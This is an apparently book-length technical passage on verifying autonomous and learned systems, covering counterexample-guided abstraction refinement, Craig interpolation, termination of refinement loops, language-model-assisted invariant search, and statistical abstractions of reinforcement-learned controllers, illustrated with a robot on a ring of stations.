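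Published specifications have the same ambiguity. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) discusses a specification for unmanned aircraft with the predicate "horizontal intruder distance > 250". The predicate refers to the perception system's output but doesn't account for errors in the distance that system reports.

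Specifications for AI agents that use software tools mostly describe actions and observations. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls, including their arguments and outputs. One of its rules is that an agent must validate an intermediate file before another tool uses it. If the record contained only tool names, a run that validated the right file would look the same as one that validated a different file at the same step. Recording the arguments distinguishes these two runs, but computation inside an opaque script never appears as a tool call, so two scripts that do different things internally can still leave the same trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats rules about the meaning of free text as beyond what its structural checks can decide.

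### One detection or the whole detector

If a predicate depends on a neural network, the specification's author also has to decide whether it concerns a single detection or the network as a whole. Bensalem and colleagues call the first kind instance-level. An instance-level "pedestrian" predicate means that, with a stated level of confidence, the probability of error about a pedestrian in the current image is below a small number ε. A model-level predicate means that the probability of a failed detection, over all inputs the network might receive next, is below ε. Evidence for an instance-level predicate comes from the network's robustness around the current input, while evidence for a model-level predicate comes from the network's reliability on the inputs it receives in operation.

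A model-level predicate has the same value in two runs of the same car as long as the network and its surroundings stay the same, so it cannot distinguish between them. It can serve as an assumption in a calculation, but it cannot express "Brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead", which needs a predicate whose value can change from one image to the next.

Bensalem and colleagues base the choice between model-level and instance-level predicates on whether perception failures are correlated with failures elsewhere. They consider a model-level predicate sufficient if the failures are uncorrelated, but recommend instance-level predicates if the failures are correlated and the verification is supposed to account for that.

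Multiplying component failure rates can greatly underestimate how often components fail together. Suppose 10% of pedestrian encounters happen in rain. In rain, the camera misses the pedestrian in 10% of encounters and the brakes underperform in 10%, independently of each other, while neither fails in dry weather. Each component then fails in 1% of encounters overall. Multiplying the two rates gives one double failure in 10,000 encounters, but the true rate is one in 1,000 because both components fail only in rain. Perception errors can also be correlated with one another. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) gives the example of a single lighting condition that corrupts several perceived features at once.

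A middle course is to give each condition its own error rate. In the example, adding a predicate "raining" would make the multiplication correct again, because the two failures are independent once the weather is known. Geng and Waite (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, bound the perception error separately for different states of the system because the error varies a great deal between states. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) assumes that the current environment condition and the system's discrete state fully determine the distribution of perception errors. That assumption fails if the specification omits a condition that affects the errors, such as rain.

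### When the test fails

The pair of traces that the search returns shows where the vocabulary lacks information. The worn robot's two traces first differ when one robot is at station 5 and the other at station 4, so an author might add the predicate "at station 4". This distinguishes the two traces, but 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 1 and 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1 still leave identical records, and the robots can continue identically from there. The author therefore has to repeat the search after each addition. (Programs can also choose the new predicates automatically, as the next section describes.) Adding "at station 5" instead would make the vocabulary sufficient in one step, but somebody has to ground the predicate. If the robot's existing observations already identify the station, this takes only a few lines of code. Otherwise the robot needs another sensor.

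The sensor doesn't have to detect the forbidden state itself. Suppose the even stations are painted white and the odd ones black, and the robot has a sensor that sees the floor. If the colour changes, the robot has moved one station, and if it stays the same, the robot has moved two. Since the robot starts at station 0, the colours reveal its exact position at every step. "White" and "black" can therefore express the rule, while "low" and "high" cannot, although each vocabulary divides the stations into two groups of four. This depends on a known starting point and a reliable sensor. If the robot might start at 0 or at 4, moving from 0 to 1 looks the same as moving from 4 to 5. For larger problems, *What sensors suffice for a robot to solve a planning problem?* presents algorithms that search for sensor designs and plans together.

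Even a posable task may have no formula in linear temporal logic. Suppose the painted-floor robot moves onto white n times, then onto black once, and onto white ever after. It has visited station 5 exactly when n leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 4. Linear temporal logic cannot express this condition, because every formula has a length beyond which adding one more white reading to an unbroken run doesn't change whether the formula holds. The robot is therefore a counterexample to another claim by Sakçak and colleagues, that any task posable in actions and observations has a formula about them if it has one about states. The specification's author can still write the check as a small program that keeps track of the station.

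If neither a predicate nor a sensor is available, the author can adopt a stricter requirement. The simplest is to forbid every trace that has the same record as a forbidden one. The remaining traces form the largest part of the original requirement that the vocabulary can express. *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) describes the equivalent idea in control theory, where a set of behaviours is "normal" if it contains every possible behaviour that looks the same as one of its members. Merging two normal sets gives another normal set, so a largest one always exists, and a program can compute it for finite-state systems.

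For the worn robot with the low/high sensor, the stricter rule allows only the record low, low, high, high, repeated forever. Only a run without slips produces that record, so the rule forbids slipping. It flags the run 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 0, which never visits station 5, because the run 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 1 does visit it and produces the same record. A robot that slips once in a thousand moves would break the stricter rule after a thousand moves on average, so most owners would rather pay for the paint than enforce the rule.

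A controller can sometimes use a weaker condition than normality. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) introduces one that generally permits more behaviour. The condition compares only lookalike runs that have so far stayed within the original requirement. This is reasonable for a controller that has prevented the other runs, but a monitor that only watches the robot has to consider every lookalike run.

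## Finding false counterexamples and refining the abstraction

A vocabulary can be detailed enough to state a rule but too coarse to prove that a system obeys it. For the robot on the ring of eight stations, the single predicate "at station 5" is enough to state the rule exactly. The robot obeys the rule because it starts at station 0 and moves two stations at a time. But a program that groups the stations by this predicate alone puts the seven permitted stations together. One of them is station 3, which leads to station 5 but which the robot never reaches, so the abstract model contains a violation that the robot never commits.

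An engineer could recognise the violation as spurious and add a predicate by hand. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this work in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Their program checks the abstract model, replays any counterexample on the detailed model and, if the replay fails, uses the point of failure to decide which group to split. Engineers usually call the method CEGAR, after the title's initials.

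The predicates that the program adds are used only in the proof, so they don't need sensors or detectors. A runtime monitor needs one for every predicate it evaluates, which is why the robot's owner had to paint the floor before a monitor could tell odd stations from even ones. A model checker can evaluate "odd station" from the station number in the model.

### Building the abstract model

The construction starts from a list of predicates and groups states that satisfy the same ones. The abstract model can move from group G to group H if some state in G can move to some state in H, and it can start in any group that contains a starting state. Logicians call this existential abstraction because the existence of one such pair of states is enough to allow a move between groups.

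With only "at station 5", the groups are {5} and {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. In the abstract model, the real move from 3 to 5 becomes a move from the large group to {5}, the move from 5 to 7 becomes a move back, and the move from 0 to 2 becomes a move from the large group to itself.

Clarke and colleagues take the first predicates from the comparisons in the program and its specification. In one of their examples, the variables x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the program compares them using x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine possible pairs fall into five groups. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a group because all three comparisons give the same results for both. A method that simplified x and y separately could not form these groups, because it would have to keep every value of both variables to determine whether they were equal.

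With k predicates, there can be up to 2^k groups. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) describes how to find the moves between groups without listing their members. For each pair of groups, a solver is given a set of constraints and determines whether any detailed state in the first group can move to one in the second. A group may therefore have infinitely many members, such as all the integers above 5, so the method works for software as well as for circuits. But ten predicates can produce 1,024 groups, which gives more than a million pairs to test.

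### Why "never" carries over and "can" does not

A short proof shows that an over-approximation is safe to rely on. Suppose the real system has a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in a forbidden state, and let [s] be the group that contains s.

- The abstract model can start in [s₀], because s₀ is a starting state.
- It can move from each [sᵢ] to [sᵢ₊₁], because sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are themselves a pair of members that justifies the move.
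- Every member of [sₙ] is forbidden, because "forbidden" is one of the predicates that define the groups.

So [s₀], [s₁], …, [sₙ] is an abstract run that breaks the rule. If the checker finds no abstract run that breaks it, no real run does either. The same reasoning applies to "eventually" rules, since a real run that never reaches its goal has an abstract counterpart that never reaches it.

The last of the three steps fails if a group mixes forbidden and permitted states, as the group of high stations does.

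The argument doesn't work in reverse. An abstract run guarantees only that some member of each group can make the next move, and that member need not be the one the real system reached. In the abstract model, the robot is in the large group because it is at station 0, but the large group leads to {5} because station 3 does. So "Some run can reach station 5" is true of the abstract model and false of the robot.

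This matters for requirements about ability, such as "from every station, the robot can get back to its charger". An over-approximation may satisfy such a requirement through a move the robot does not have. To prove the requirement, the author needs an under-approximation, an abstract model that allows only behaviour the real system has. One way is to allow a move from G to H only if every member of G can move to some member of H. The system can then follow the abstract run whichever member it is at. The large group loses its move to {5} under this definition, because only one of its seven stations leads there.

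### Checking, replaying and splitting

The refinement loop has three steps.

1. Check the abstract model. If no run breaks the rule, report that the system obeys it and stop.
2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the detailed model. If a real run follows it, report that run and stop.
3. Otherwise, split a group so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 1.

The replay tracks the set of detailed states that a real run could have reached so far. It begins with the starting states in the counterexample's first group. At each step, it computes every successor of the current states and discards those outside the next group. If any states remain at the end, the program can trace a real violation back from them, but if none remain at some step, the counterexample is spurious. For the robot, the set starts as {0}. Station 0 leads only to 2, which is not in {5}, so the replay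 fails at the first move.

Clarke and colleagues then sort the members of the group where the replay got stuck. The replay reached some of them, here only station 0. Others are bad states, which the replay did not reach but from which the counterexample's next move is possible, here only station 3. Stations 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 are neither. The spurious run exists because the abstract model groups stations 0 and 3 together, so any refinement that separates them removes it, and the other five stations can go on either side.

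A simple policy is to split off only the bad state:

| Round | Groups | Abstract counterexample | Why the replay fails | Split off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {5}, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7} | large group, 5 | only 3 leads to 5 | 3 |
| 2 | {5}, {3}, {0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7} | large group, 3, 5 | only 1 leads to 3 | 1 |
| 3 | {5}, {3}, {1}, {0, 2, 4, 6, 7} | large group, 1, 3, 5 | only 7 leads to 1 | 7 |
| 4 | {5}, {3}, {1}, {7}, {0, 2, 4, 6} | none | | |

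In the fourth round, the robot's group contains only even stations, which lead only to one another, so the check succeeds. This took three refinements and five abstract states. If the program had added the predicate "odd station" in the first round instead, the groups would have been {5}, {1, 3, 7} and {0, 2, 4, 6}, and the check would have succeeded after one refinement with three abstract states.

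Five stations can go on either side, so there are 32 ways to split the large group in two. All 32 remove the first counterexample and leave three groups, and nothing in that counterexample favours one split over another, but only the split into even and odd stations completes the proof. The group that contains 0 must also contain 2, 4 and 6, or the robot would move from it into the group that contains station 3. It cannot contain 1 or 7, because 1 leads to 3 and 7 leads to 1.

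Clarke and colleagues aim for the split that creates the fewest groups, since a small model takes little computation to check. They prove that finding this split is NP-hard when states consist of several variables, so nobody knows an algorithm that always finds it quickly. Their program uses a shortcut and puts all the undecided states with the bad ones. On the robot, this shortcut splits off 0, then 2, 4 and 6. It finishes after four refinements with six abstract states, which is slightly worse than the simple policy.

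The program of Clarke and colleagues did better on real hardware. Fujitsu's engineers had done much of the simplification by hand before the loop started, reducing the description of a multimedia processor from about 61,500 lines to about 10,600, with roughly 500 registers. Two leading model checkers still could not verify the reduced design. The program abstracted 144 variables, made three refinements and found a bug that nobody had discovered. On smaller designs the benefit varied. Compared with a checker that only removed variables with no influence on the property (like the doors and shelves for the robot's rule), the loop cut the running time by about three quarters for a PCI bus but by only a seventh for a design called "guidance".

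### A real violation and an endless one

The robot with the worn wheel sometimes advances one station instead of two, so stations 3 and 4 both lead to 5. The first counterexample still goes straight from the large group to 5, and the replay still fails, because station 0 leads only to 1 and 2. The program splits off {3, 4}. The next counterexample goes through {3, 4} to 5 and fails for the same reason, so the program splits off {1, 2}, the stations that lead to 3 or 4. The third counterexample is {0, 6, 7}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, and its replay reaches 5. One of the real runs the replay finds is 0, 1, 3, 5, in which the robot slips only on the first move.

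Two spurious counterexamples therefore came before the real one. A spurious counterexample rules out only one way for the system to break the rule. The predicate "odd station" would not have helped either, because the robot can slip from station 4, an even station, directly to 5.

Requirements with "eventually" produce counterexamples that never end. In the low/high model, "eventually high" failed because the abstract robot could stay low forever. A program cannot replay an infinite run step by step, but it only needs to check a limited number of rounds of the repeating part. If the smallest group in that part has m detailed states, a real run that goes round m + 1 times must visit one of them twice, so it can repeat the stretch between those visits forever. Clarke and colleagues give the bound as m rounds, which is one too few. For example, a traffic light that goes from red to green to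 yellow can spend two steps in a row in the group {green, yellow}, but never three, so checking only two rounds would wrongly suggest that it can stay there forever.

The low group has four stations, so five steps are enough. The replay goes from {0} to {2}, and station 2 leads to station 4, which is high, so the run is spurious. Splitting the low stations into {0, 1} and {2, 3} removes this run, because the first pair leads only to the second pair and the second pair leads only to high stations.

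### How an interpolant proposes a predicate

Splitting off individual states helps little when a program has unbounded integer variables. The refinement then needs a formula that covers infinitely many states, which Craig interpolation can provide.

The program first writes the replay as a set of constraints. For the robot's first counterexample, with s₀ and s₁ for its first two stations, they are

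s₀ = 0, s₁ = s₀ + 2 (mod 8), s₁ = 5.

No values satisfy all three, so the counterexample is spurious. The program then splits the list in two at some moment, here just before the move. The past is s₀ = 0, and the future contains the other two constraints, which together require s₀ to be 3. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the past, contradicts the future and mentions only variables that occur in both. The only shared variable is s₀, so the interpolant describes a single state, and the program can use it as a predicate.

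Any formula that is true at station 0 and false at station 3 is an interpolant, such as "at station 0", "not at station 3", "below station 3" or "at an even station". An interpolant separates the states that the replay reached from the bad states, and *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) describes a checker that uses interpolation to do this. The strongest interpolant, "at station 0", gives the same split as Clarke's shortcut. The weakest, "not at station 3", gives the first step of the policy in the table.

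A longer counterexample can be cut after any move. A solver can return one interpolant for each cut, so that each interpolant, together with the next move, implies the next interpolant. If the constraints describe any run of that length and not just one abstract path, as in Rümmer's account, adding all the interpolants as predicates removes every spurious violation of that length at once, though longer ones may remain.

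Solvers build interpolants from their proof that the constraints have no solution. Rümmer explains that such a proof tends to use only the facts it needs, so the predicates tend to concern what keeps the system from reaching the error. For example, a proof that the robot cannot get from 0 to 5 in one move does not need facts about a door or a shelf.

In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) added interpolation to Blast, a model checker for C programs, and applied it to programs of more than 130,000 lines. They attribute their ability to check programs of this size to smaller abstractions. A checker that follows the structure of the program can keep a separate list of predicates for each point in the code. Twenty predicates applied everywhere could divide the states at each point into about a million groups, while a point that needs only three of them has at most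 eight.

### Why the choice of predicate decides the cost

*Domain-Type-Guided Refinement Selection Based on Sliced Path Prefixes* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2015) shows how the choice of interpolant affects the checker's work on a short program with a loop counter i and a Boolean variable b. The checker finds an error path that is impossible for two independent reasons, one involving i and one involving b. If the interpolant involves b, the checker has two values to track and soon completes the proof, whereas with i it usually has to work through the loop one pass at a time.

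The solver's internal algorithms determine which of the two it returns, and nothing in its input identifies the variable that counts the passes. Beyer and colleagues therefore change the input rather than the solver. They drop different constraints from the impossible path to make several weaker versions, each still impossible but for a different reason. The solver returns a set of interpolants for each version. Any of these sets also rules out the original path, so the checker can pick one by a simple preference, such as yes-or-no variables before loop counters. Tests in a companion paper, *Sliced Path Prefixes*, show that a single error path can allow a wide range of refinements and that the choice significantly affects how effective and efficient the verification is.

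Such a preference is a rule of thumb, and nobody has a reliable general rule. *Abstraction Refinement Algorithms for Timed Automata* (2019), which covers models with clocks, uses the smallest interpolant, assuming this keeps the abstraction coarse. The paper acknowledges that a different interpolant might save later refinements, and that nobody can yet predict how its algorithms will perform on a given model. In the robot example, for instance, all 32 splits looked equally good in the first round.

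Adding every candidate predicate at once can greatly increase the time or memory that checking needs. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* reports such blow-ups on its test problems, and more conclusive results from trying the predicates in smaller sets.

A proof can fail even when the predicates are adequate, because the checker may allow moves that no member of a group can make. Jhala and McMillan (2007), in *Interpolant-Based Transition Relation Approximation*, point out that computing the abstract moves exactly can take exponentially many calls to the solver, so most software checkers use a looser over-approximation that allows some of these impossible moves. Suppose a checker had the predicate "odd station" but, to save time, allowed a move from the even group to the odd one. Splitting the groups further would then waste effort. Jhala and McMillan instead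 use interpolants to remove such moves, and show that this always leads to a proof if the predicates are adequate.

### When the loop ends

If the detailed model is finite, the loop must end, because every refinement increases the number of groups and there can't be more groups than states. The robot's model has eight states and begins with two groups, so the loop needs at most six refinements. In the worst case, the abstract model becomes as detailed as the original, and checking it gives an exact answer.

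This guarantee is weak for large models. On a ring of 1,000 stations, with the same start, move and rule, splitting off one bad station at a time would take 499 refinements, one for each odd station other than 5, while splitting on "odd station" would still take only one. On the model with doors and shelves, a loop that had to separate most of the states could run out of memory before it finished.

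If the detailed model is infinite, the loop can run forever. For example, if the ring were an endless corridor with a station for every integer, the policy in the table would split off 3, then 1, −1, −3 and so on, and each new counterexample would be one move longer than the last. Clarke's shortcut would also run forever, splitting off 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. "Odd station" would still settle the question in one refinement.

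The same thing happens in ordinary software. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) gives the example of a program that copies i into x and j into y, then subtracts one from both x and y until x is zero. If i and j were equal, y must now be zero too. A counterexample that skips the loop produces predicates such as x = 0 and y = 0. The next, which goes through the loop once, produces x = 1 and y = 1, and later counterexamples produce predicates with larger and larger numbers. Yet the predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y are enough for a proof, because "if i = j, then x = y" remains true on every pass.

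Interpolation alone does not prevent this. For the run that goes through the loop once, x = i − 1 and y = j − 1 form a valid interpolant, and a run with two passes can produce x = i − 2. Jhala and McMillan therefore restrict the language of the interpolants. At first the only constant allowed is 0, and the limit rises only when no interpolant exists within it. Without the constant 1, the solver can no longer produce a formula specific to one pass and has to find a relation that holds on all of them, here "if i = j, then x = y".

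This guarantees that the loop ends whenever some finite set of predicates is enough for a proof. Each restricted language contains finitely many predicates, and each round either adds a new one or raises the limit, so the program eventually reaches a language that contains such a set. The guarantee covers only rules that the system obeys and that can be proved with finitely many predicates.

Another remedy is to treat the counterexample as a small program. In *Path Invariants*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2007) consider a loop that runs n times and on each pass adds either 1 to a and 2 to b, or 2 to a and 1 to b. At the end, a + b should equal 3n. If the loop always takes the first option, the usual method never finishes, because it collects the predicates i = k, a = k and b = 2k for every number of passes k, where i is the loop counter. They instead extract the part of the program that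 the counterexample passes through, including the loop, and look for an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. The invariant a + b = 3i (with i ≤ n) removes all the longer versions of the counterexample in one refinement. The search only considers formulas that fit certain templates, such as linear equations, so it can fail if the proof needs something else.

No method ends on every program, because no algorithm can decide for all programs with unbounded integers whether they ever reach a given state. In practice, engineers set a time limit. If the loop reaches it, the specification's author has neither a proof nor a violation, and the number of refinements doesn't indicate how close the loop was to finding either.

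### Language models as a source of predicates

The hard part is guessing a useful predicate, and a solver can check the guess, so engineers have begun to use language models to propose candidates. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (Jiang, 2026) describes HornCraft, a system in which a language model proposes formulas and a solver accepts only those it can verify, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong verdict.

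To prove that a program never reaches an error, HornCraft builds an over-approximation from proposed invariants. To prove that a program can reach one, it uses an under-approximation made of summaries, each of which describes the effect of many steps at once. A summary may leave out possible runs but cannot add impossible ones, so any error HornCraft finds through summaries is real.

Jiang's example is a loop with a step counter i, a phase counter p that returns to 0 every 1,000 steps, and a number x that grows by two per step in the first half of each cycle and stays constant in the second half. After the program starts, p = 0 and x = i must never both be true. The program breaks this rule after 1,000 steps, and a checker that advances one step at a time must take all 1,000 to find the violation. The language model instead generates two summaries. In the first 500 steps, i grows by 500 and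 x by 1,000, and in the next 500, i grows by 500 and x does not change. It also supplies a formula for the intermediate states in each summary, so the solver doesn't have to search for them. The solver can first verify summaries of two, four or eight steps and combine them into longer ones. Once it has verified both 500-step summaries, the checker can use them to reach the violation in two steps.

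Jiang tested HornCraft on 260 arithmetic problems from a solver competition that Spacer, an established solver, had not settled in 30 minutes. HornCraft settled 228 of them, proving the error unreachable in 186 and finding a violation in 42. Without the summaries, it found only 22 violations. The gain matters because the refinement loop finds violations many steps from the start only after it has ruled out the shorter spurious ones.

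### What the loop takes as correct

Refinement repairs only the abstract model. The replay compares that model with the detailed one, not the physical robot, so if the detailed model leaves out wheel slip, the proof still doesn't cover a robot that slips on a worn wheel. The replay also has to compute where whole sets of detailed states lead, which is much harder when the controller is a neural network, as the next section explains.

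The loop also relies on the labelling function being correct. Suppose the forbidden station has a wet floor, and the owner, who counts from 1, calls it station 5. Station numbers in the model start at 0, so the wet floor is at the model's station 4, but the labelling function makes "at station 5" true at the model's station 5. The loop correctly proves that the robot never visits the model's station 5, while the robot crosses the wet floor on every lap. Refinement cannot correct this, because new predicates divide the model's states without changing the meaning of "at station 5".

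The loop also doesn't check whether the rule matches what the owner wants. Suppose the owner forbade station 5 only because people queue there in the afternoon, but wrote "always, not at station 5". If the worn robot makes the run 0, 1, 3, 5 in the morning, the replay confirms the violation. The counterexample is not spurious, since the robot really can make this run, but it is a false alarm, since the owner doesn't object to it. Splitting groups cannot remove it, because an over-approximation keeps every real run however fine it becomes. The owner has to rewrite the rule, as discussed in the section on agents that call software tools. A miss is harder to notice because it produces no counterexample. If people also queue at station 6 but the rule doesn't mention it, the loop will still prove the rule for the robot without slips, which passes through station 6 on every lap.

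## Refining abstractions when the controller is learned

The refinement loop computes where whole sets of states can lead, so it needs an exact transition rule. Engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning often have no such rule. In this training, a program tries actions and adjusts a neural network to collect more reward. The trained network, or policy, is an exact function, but its effect depends on the machine it controls. The engineer may have only a slow simulator of that machine, or the machine itself, and these can produce runs but can't list all the successors of a set of states.

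### Building the abstract model from runs

The usual substitute is to label recorded runs and let the abstract model move from one group to another if some run did. The model may then lack behaviour that the real system has, in which case it is no longer an over-approximation. Suppose the robot with the worn wheel slips on one move in a thousand. In 100 runs of eight moves each, the chance that it never slips is 0.999^800, or about 45%. If no run includes a slip, the model contains only stations 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a checker would prove that the robot never visits station 5, although it eventually will.

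Replaying a counterexample can also no longer rule out a violation. The engineer has to run the system many times, and a single run that follows the counterexample confirms the violation. If none of n independent runs follows it, the probability that any given run will is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 such runs that limit is 0.3%, so a million runs in service could still include about 3,000 violations.

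*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar gap in black-box checking, which learns a model of an unknown system and then checks the model. Even if the model passes, someone must still show that the system conforms to it. The paper's own method assumes that the transition probabilities are known. A sampling-based planner suggests actions, a learning algorithm turns the suggestions into a small controller, and a model checker accepts or rejects the controller. Poor sampling can therefore waste time but cannot produce a false certificate.

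When the probabilities are unknown, statistics can still limit the error. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that sets a battery's charging current every 15 seconds. The battery must reach 90% charge within 80 minutes, and until then must stay at or below 4.2 volts and 45°C. Each label records which of 20 bands the charge is in and whether the voltage and temperature are within their limits.

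An abstract state in their model is a short sequence of labels that occurred in some run. One sequence can follow another if it starts with all but the first label of the other. The length of the sequences matters, as the original eight-station robot, which never slips, shows. With two labels per state, "low, low" can follow itself, so the model still contains the spurious run that stays low forever. With three labels, the only sequences are low-low-high, low-high-high, high-high-low and high-low-low. Each has exactly one successor, so the spurious run disappears without any new predicate.

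Coppola and colleagues used abstract states that were each a sequence of six labels, and simulated 100,000 charges with random starting conditions, manufacturing differences and wear. The first controller failed the check. They then divided the starting conditions into eight regions by voltage and temperature and trained a separate controller for each, and this set passed. The final model had 166 abstract states, and 13 of the 100,000 runs together contained all of them. Because so few runs were enough to produce the whole model, a further run is unlikely to add a new state. This gives a guarantee, with 99.9999% confidence, that at least 99.956% of new charges satisfy the specification.

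That still allows 444 failures in a million charges, and it covers only simulated batteries whose starting conditions follow the same distribution as the sample. The evidence is weaker for the deadline than for the voltage and temperature limits. A charge that lasts an hour produces 240 labels from only 20 charge bands, so it must produce six identical labels in a row. The domino rule allows that sequence to follow itself forever. The paper says the bands are narrow to avoid such loops, but does not explain how six-label sequences could exclude them.

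### How likely a sample is to miss a mode

A sample misleads most when the system has a rare mode, a situation in which it follows a different rule. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this with a simulated cart on a track. The track has a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the right-hand reward. A planner chooses actions by searching with a program that predicts the cart's motion. To be accepted, the program must reproduce every step of N random runs.

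If a fraction r of random runs touches the wall, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. A program that leaves out the wall but is otherwise exact passes the test if and only if all N runs miss the wall. The table gives this probability for walls at increasing distances from the start. With a correct program, the planner scores 17.77 at every wall position.

| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Planner's score if the program omits it |
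|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | under 0.0001% | about 0 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 3.6% | about 0 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

In a direct test with the wall at position 8, the formula, using a separate estimate of r, predicted that the faulty program would pass 66.2% of the time, and it passed 66.7% of 300 tests. Aguilar Martín defines the danger of a faulty program as the harm it does in use multiplied by its chance of being accepted. A nearby wall poses little danger by this measure because the test almost always finds it.

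Reducing the permitted prediction error from 0.3 to a billionth did not change how often the test caught the omission, because the faulty program's predictions are exactly right on any sample that misses the omitted mode. More data does help. A second, independent sample of 40 runs reduces the chance of missing the wall at position 8 from 63% to about 40%. A 95% chance of seeing a mode at least once requires about 3/r runs, where r is the probability that a single run shows the mode. That is 262 runs for the wall at position 8 and about 1,250 for the wall at position 10. Since r is unknown for a mode nobody has seen, the engineer has to decide how rare a mode must be for missing it to be acceptable, and choose the number of runs, N, accordingly.

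A cart that moves at random rarely encounters the wall, but the planner with the faulty program drove into it in every episode because the program predicted a clear path to the large reward. A single run under the planner's control would have exposed the error. Samples should therefore come from the controller that will be used, and the engineer needs new ones whenever retraining changes the controller's behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and later discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training runs there included no forklifts. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until there is enough data about them.

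Aguilar Martín also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, write the prediction programs. The instructions omitted the wall at position 8. In all 20 independent samples that lacked the wall, the resulting program passed the test and the planner drove into the wall. When the sample included the wall, both models wrote the correct rule every time. When the mode was instead a region in a plane, such as a disc that stops whatever enters it, none of 156 attempts recovered the region, even though the sample contained examples. A more capable model might do better on the disc, but if the sample lacks the mode, any model has to get it from the instructions or from prior knowledge.

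### Finding the cause of a suspicious counterexample

A model built from recorded runs can also contain behaviour that never occurred, because it can join the beginning of one run to the end of another. Suppose a hospital's delivery robots must never enter the clean room after being in the workshop. Some recorded runs go from the workshop through a corridor to the store, and others go from the office through the same corridor to the clean room. If the model has one state for the corridor, it contains the run "workshop, corridor, clean room", although no robot made it.

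Joined runs can produce false violations of rules about order, deadlines or "eventually". They cannot produce a false violation of a simple prohibition such as "never at station 5" if the model contains only moves from runs with permitted starts. In that case, a reported violation means that at least one of those runs was labelled "at station 5", although the label itself may be wrong.

A counterexample can look implausible because the labels are wrong, the grouping is too coarse, or a predicate is missing. The following tests distinguish these causes.

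1. **Check the labels against an independent measurement**, such as camera footage or a door sensor. Perhaps the map draws the clean room one metre too large, so that robots passing its door receive the label "clean room". The repair is to correct the labelling function, relabel every run and rebuild the model.
2. **Try to reproduce the counterexample with correct labels.** If a run follows it, the violation is real, and the repair is to change the controller or the rule.
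3. **Compare the detailed records at the state where the two fragments meet.** Take the runs that enter this state as the counterexample does and the runs that leave it as the counterexample does. If robots from the workshop keep to the left of the corridor and robots bound for the clean room keep to the right, the records already separate them and the grouping is too coarse. The repair is to split the corridor in two, or to use longer label sequences.
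4. **If the records do not separate them, look for an unrecorded difference.** Perhaps all the robots wait in a single queue, for so long that their recent labels are identical, and the controller picks the exit by the parcel's address. The engineer can place a robot in the queue repeatedly and change one thing at a time until its exit changes. The repair is to add a predicate for whatever made the difference, here "carrying a parcel for the clean room".

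The first test checks the labels because errors in them corrupt the other comparisons. In the third test, the engineer should look for a separating rule in half of the runs and try it on the other half, because with 30 recorded quantities and only 20 runs, some quantity will probably separate the two sets by chance. If the fourth test finds no difference that matters, the engineer should not dismiss the counterexample, since it may be real but rare.

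Even a successful repair removes the counterexample only from the model. If 400 recorded runs left the workshop and none entered the clean room, up to about 0.75% of future runs might still enter it.

Skipping the diagnosis can lead to wasted retraining. In the battery study, the counterexamples were starting conditions whose first six labels matched an abstract state from which the model could break the specification. Some charges that began from these conditions may have finished correctly, since the model can join parts of different runs. Coppola and colleagues trained eight new controllers without checking which charges had actually failed. This produced a model that passed, but retraining would not have helped if the charge bands had been too wide.

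### When the whole system has a formula

Some learned controllers and the machines they control are simple enough to write down as formulas. A solver can then check the abstraction exactly, but its size remains a problem. A uniform grid must use its smallest cells everywhere, even where the specification tolerates large errors. In *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) let the permitted error vary across the state space.

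In one example, a number between 1 and 16 doubles at each step, and the permitted error grows from 0.5 at 1 to 3 at 13. A method with cells of equal size has to keep the error below 0.5 everywhere and needs 32 abstract states, while a method with cells of different sizes needs 8. On a system with two variables, the variable-size method needed 171 states, and an older method with a uniform grid needed 400.

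Each cell has a single successor, found by following its centre. This shortcut hid the movement of the braking car. Here, a solver proves how far the real system can be from the centre, so the engineer can enlarge each forbidden region by that distance. If a cell exceeds its permitted error, the program splits it and every cell that leads to it, because errors build up from one cell to the next. In one test that began with 300 cells, one cell failed, and the program reached a valid abstraction with 358 cells.

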